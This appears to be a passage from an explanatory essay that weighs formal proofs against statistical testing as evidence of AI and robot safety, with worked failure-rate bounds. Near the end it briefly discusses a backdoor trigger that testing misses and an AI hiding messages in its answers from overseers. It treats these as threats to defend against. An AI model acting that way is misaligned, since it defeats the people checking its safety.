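Proofs apply to symbols, and critics doubt that anyone can describe the physical world in symbols accurately enough. Engineers formally checked software for the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing. The check ruled out certain bugs but did not cover faulty transistors or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for perhaps a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave a failure rate of around 40%.

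Supporters reply that a model can be incomplete and still sound, meaning everything it implies is true. The warehouse model is sound as long as nobody moves faster than 3 m/s. Supporters would also add a monitor that compares the model with sensor data and switches to a cautious backup controller if they don't match.

But soundness is still a claim about the world. Someone on a scooter at 6 m/s covers 3 m while the robot stops, so the two could collide. Raising the assumed speed to 10 m/s would cover the scooter, but the robot would then have to brake whenever anyone was within 6 m, and in a busy warehouse it might hardly move. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a harder example. If a cautious model cannot distinguish safe code from code that exploits an unknown security flaw, the system can never run any code. Distinguishing them probably takes nearly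 as much intelligence as the AI has.

Biology raises the same problem on a larger scale. Critics argue that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating a human body for years, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Supporters would check only whether any of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell. A model could check the proteins in pairs, but this would also block some useful gene therapies. Other supporters would let a DNA synthesis machine make only sequences on an approved list. The proof would then address whether the machine makes only those sequences, and biologists would still have to decide which ones to approve.

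Critics also point out that a precise model needs precise starting data. Mapping one millionth of a human brain, for example, produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Supporters answer that only exact predictions need such data, and that a bound on the possible outcomes is often enough. This is a good answer for the warehouse robot, whose model needs data on where everyone is but not on what they are thinking.

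Supporters and critics also disagree about whether AI will help in time. Supporters expect it to write models, specifications and proofs much faster than people can. Critics accept this for proofs but doubt it for models and specifications. AI systems have since become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check, so the bottleneck is now the models and specifications. Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, notes that the proof checker Lean can verify a formal proof automatically but cannot check whether the theorem is the one people meant.

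Finally, a proof about a machine's design does not show that the physical machine matches the design. The machine may have a manufacturing fault or a hidden modification, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the hardware it runs on. Supporters value proofs because companies or countries that distrust each other can check them independently. That advantage holds for software and mathematics, but someone trustworthy still has to inspect a physical machine.

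Even supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI consider it unsuitable for making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended. They recommend it for tasks whose science is well understood, such as running power grids and supply chains. They add that a guarantee need not extend far into the future. A verifier can let a powerful controller act as long as a trusted backup could still bring the system to safety after the next two steps, so the verifier never has to predict the controller's behaviour over a whole year.

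Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, favours combining formal verification with other methods, but argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that many papers claim too much for it. If chatbots are out of scope, much of the remaining disagreement is about how many important tasks have a world model that is both sound and precise enough to be useful.

### The certification trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for certifying that AI systems are aligned can have all three of these properties:

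- soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system
- completeness: it certifies every aligned system, with a certificate that covers all possible inputs
- tractability: its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system.

One reason is that checking even a simple property of a neural network exactly is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no procedure can do it quickly for every network. For systems that can run any computation, no checking program can always give the right answer, even with unlimited time. Agarwal notes that language models with fixed context windows are not such systems.

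The other reason is lack of evidence. A fast procedure can try only a limited number of inputs, and a misaligned system may behave perfectly on all of them. Suppose a system outputs 1 for inputs above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 both output 1 at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. A procedure that tries only those inputs cannot tell the two systems apart, so to be sound it has to reject both, including the aligned one.

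This second argument applies only to procedures that run the system on chosen inputs. A verifier that reads the system's parameters could look up θ and settle the example immediately. Many real tools read the parameters, including the one in Agarwal's experiment. That tool tracked the range of values that each part of a small network could produce and proved a safety property over as much as 49% of the intended region. Testing could not cover the proven portion of the region one input at a time, because it contains infinitely many inputs.

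The tool left at least 64% of the region uncertified, but it did not necessarily reject a safe network. The network was right at only 95% of the points on a test grid, so the property may have been false somewhere in the region.

The argument from computation is stronger, but it is a worst-case result showing only that no fast, exact procedure works for all networks. A developer needs a certificate for only one system and can choose a design that is easy to check. The trilemma therefore leaves room for three partial guarantees.

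| Property given up | What remains possible | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractability | An exact answer for a bounded problem | Solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou | Running time can grow exponentially |
| Completeness | A proof for a limited range of inputs | Tools that track ranges of values | No guarantee outside the range |
| Soundness | A limit on the chance of certifying a misaligned system | Statistical tests | Needs representative inputs and a correct measure of harm |

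Guaranteed Safe AI can do without completeness, because rejecting some safe systems is expensive and reduces usefulness but does not endanger anyone. Agarwal asks people who make safety claims to state which property they gave up, what the remaining guarantee covers and what it leaves out.

### Proofs as evidence of understanding

Alignment researchers have also disagreed about why a proof would be valuable. AI Impacts' August 2019 interview, *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, lists Shah's differences with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including that he had less faith that people could write proofs that AI systems are safe.

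Some researchers in the debate valued a proof mainly as a sign that the designers understood their system. Someone who designs a sorting algorithm already knows why its output is in order, and a proof is mostly a record of that reason. On this view, the proof itself contributes little to safety, but the lack of one suggests that the designers cannot predict what their system will do.

Others replied that concepts such as deception have clear cases but no exact definition. Clear cases are enough for a test, but a proof has to cover every possible situation. They also pointed to wind tunnels and crash tests as evidence that engineers rely heavily on testing. The first group answered that engineers start from known principles and use tests to catch mistakes and missing factors. Engineers can add a safety margin by making a beam twice as strong as necessary, but nobody knows how to add a similar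 margin to an AI system.

In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), a podcast interview, Gross gives a more precise version of the argument from understanding. He says that finding proofs of reasonable length about neural networks is "in some sense" equivalent to understanding them. Checking every case requires no insight, but the number of cases soon becomes unmanageable. A shorter proof has to use some fact about how the network works.

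By this standard, a correct theorem with a vacuous bound, such as CPO's, is weak evidence of understanding, because it does not explain why the algorithm stayed close to its limit in the original experiments. The effective horizon is better evidence, because its success in ranking games suggests the theory captures part of what makes a game hard.

### What a run of clean tests establishes

Suppose a system fails in a share p of trials and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is

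(1 − p)ⁿ.

This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n clean trials, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The table shows how many clean trials different claims require, and how long one robot would take to run them at ten minutes each.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time for one robot |
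|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | 2 days |
| Below 0.5% | 600 | 4 days |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | 7 months |
| Below 0.0001% | 3 million | 57 years |

If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. For 600 trials, that is 0.8% instead of 0.5%.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles safely, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. They are right to say "probably", because the confidence in that claim is only about 63%. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is three per million miles.

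The rule does not depend on how the system works, so it applies equally to a simple robot and a huge neural network. But the trials have to be representative, the tester has to notice every failure, and the system must not change afterwards. If the monitor misses some harm, the true limit is higher than the calculated one.

Passing a test is also weaker evidence of safety when a developer tests several systems and releases one that passes. An unsafe system that fails in 1% of trials has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If a developer tests 20 such systems, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will pass. New trials on the chosen system would solve this problem, as long as the developer does not keep choosing new systems until one passes those as well.

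### A bound from 1,000 sampled runs

The 3/n rule is the simplest case of a more general method. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) calculates bounds on a policy's failure rate from sampled runs, including failed runs, without needing a model of how the robot moves.

The researchers use the runs to fit two barrier certificates, one strict and one more lenient. These functions mark the states from which the policy seems to stay safe. States that only the lenient certificate marks are tentatively unsafe, so the agent trains more from starting points that lead to them. The researchers then calculate the bounds again.

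The underlying theorem links the number of runs N, the number of violations and the number of adjustable parameters in the certificate to a failure rate ε. With no violations and one parameter, its condition becomes

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ,

where δ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. For δ = 0.05, this is the 3/n rule. Prashant and Easwaran used 1,000 runs and a δ of 0.001, for which ε would be about 0.7%. Violations and extra parameters both raise the bound.

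The next table shows their lower and upper bounds for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole. Every method began with 100,000 episodes of ordinary PPO training and then had another 100,000.

| Training | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| First 100,000 episodes | 11%–41% | 21%–48% |
| Then targeted practice | 9%–18% | 10%–15% |
| Then more ordinary PPO | 20%–45% | 21%–43% |
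| Then curriculum adversarial training | 9%–24% | 10%–19% |

Targeted practice gave the lowest upper bound on both tasks. A possible failure rate of 15% or 18% is far too high for a robot near people, but the bounds are still informative, unlike the vacuous ones for CPO and the humanoid robot.

The published percentages may be somewhat too low, because they come from a shortened formula. With one parameter and no violations, that formula gives a bound of 0 after any number of runs, which no finite sample can justify. The theorem itself gives a bound of 0.7% for 1,000 runs.

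The proof also assumes that the sampled runs are representative of deployment. This is often the most doubtful assumption when a robot moves from a simulator to the real world, though Prashant and Easwaran call it trivial. A statistical theorem can correct for chance in the sample but not for conditions missing from it.

### Combining a proof with tests

A proof gives a failure rate for a world in which its premises hold. Let p be that proved rate, q the chance that a premise fails, and r the failure rate if one does. Then

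chance of harm = (1 − q)p + qr.

Suppose p is one in a million, q is 5% and r is 10%. The first term is about 0.0001% and the second is 0.5%, so the total is about 0.5%. Running 600 trials without a failure supports the same figure.

| Proved rate p | Chance that premises fail q | Failure rate then r | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
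| 10⁻⁶ | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.001% | 10% | 0.0002% |

Making the proved rate a thousand times smaller has no visible effect on the risk, while making the premises five times more reliable cuts it to a fifth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) made this point about estimates of catastrophic risk in *Probing the Improbable*, using the safety of the Large Hadron Collider as a test case. If a calculated probability is much smaller than the chance of a flaw in the calculation, it is a poor guide to the real risk.

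The 0.5% from the trials is an upper limit at 95% confidence, and the true rate could be far lower. The 0.5% from the proof is an average over two possibilities, that its premise is true or that it is false. If 10,000 robots each do one job and depend on the same premise, there is a 95% chance of almost no failures and a 5% chance of about 1,000. An insurer might care only about the average of 50, but a regulator would want to know that the failures could all happen together.

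Tests can also show whether the premises hold. If a failed premise causes failure in 10% of trials, only about 4% of systems with that problem would pass 30 trials in a row. Thirty passed trials therefore lower the chance that a premise has failed from 5% to about 0.2%, and the chance of harm from 0.5% to about 0.02%.

The value of r is usually unknown, and a small r is harder to detect. But a very small r also means little harm, which limits the remaining risk. After 600 clean trials, the risk is highest when r is about 1 in 600, and even then the chance of harm is only about 0.003%. Combining the proof and the trials therefore gives a figure more than 100 times lower than the 0.5% that each gave alone.

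This works only if the tests include the conditions in which the premises would fail. If the filter for the car assumes good brakes and every trial takes place on a dry road, 600 clean trials are no evidence of how it behaves on ice. The 5% is also usually a judgement. That figure would be far too optimistic for the humanoid robot, because the experimenters knew they had not met the theorem's conditions. If q is 1, the formula leaves only r, which has to be estimated from tests.

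### When a proof should count for more

A proof is most useful for failures too rare to test for. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. A proof can establish a lower rate without those trials, but only if its premises are reliable enough. If r is 10%, the chance that the premises fail has to be below 1 in 100,000 just to keep the second term of the formula below one in a million. Software comes closest to meeting this requirement, because engineers build computers to follow exact rules. For example, engineers have formally verified seL4, a complete operating-system kernel.

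Combining independent safeguards can also produce a very low failure rate. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components each fail at most once in n uses and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² uses, or once in a million for n = 1,000. But if 1% of the first component's failures have a cause that also disables the second, the joint rate rises to about 11 in a million. Testers can check each component with a few thousand trials, but they would need far more to check independence directly.

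Proofs also deserve more weight when a system may face adversaries. The 3/n rule holds only if the trials resemble actual use, and an attacker looks for inputs unlike those in the trials. If one prompt in a billion triggers a backdoor, 600 ordinary prompts will almost certainly miss it, but someone who knows that prompt can use it every time. A proof that covers every input also covers this prompt. The attacker may then target the proof's premises instead, for example by tampering with the hardware, so the premises need to be hard to attack.

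The AI itself could also be the adversary, if it tries to pass hidden messages in its answers. Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI suggest requiring a proof that each answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, so it would have at most one bit to influence anyone with.

A proof also deserves more trust if engineers can monitor its premises. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, though some critics disagree, because it can lower q in the formula. If a monitor detects 90% of premise failures in time for a backup to take over, q falls from 5% to 0.5% and the chance of harm falls from 0.5% to 0.05%. Timing is essential because detecting weak brakes during an emergency stop is too late. A gentle brake test at the start of the journey would let the car keep a longer distance.

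### When tests should count for more

Tests deserve more weight when the proof's premises are known to be false, or when nobody can tell how likely they are to be true. Tests can also reflect factors that the designers left out of their model. A worn tyre, a slow sensor or a mistake in the code affects a road test even if no engineer thought of it. This makes tests especially useful for learned systems, whose designers often cannot explain how they work.

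Tests also have an advantage over proofs when people can recognise a harm but cannot define it. Someone can read a chatbot's response and judge that it encourages violence, but a proof would need a formal definition of encouragement.

Testing works best when the acceptable failure rate is not extremely low and a failure during the test does little damage. A company can run 600 simulated deliveries, or collect 600 chatbot responses that nobody outside the laboratory sees. Releasing a dangerous virus 600 times to find out how often containment fails would be unacceptable, so the remaining options are to rely on a proof with doubtful premises, to use evidence from less dangerous substitutes, or not to run the experiment.
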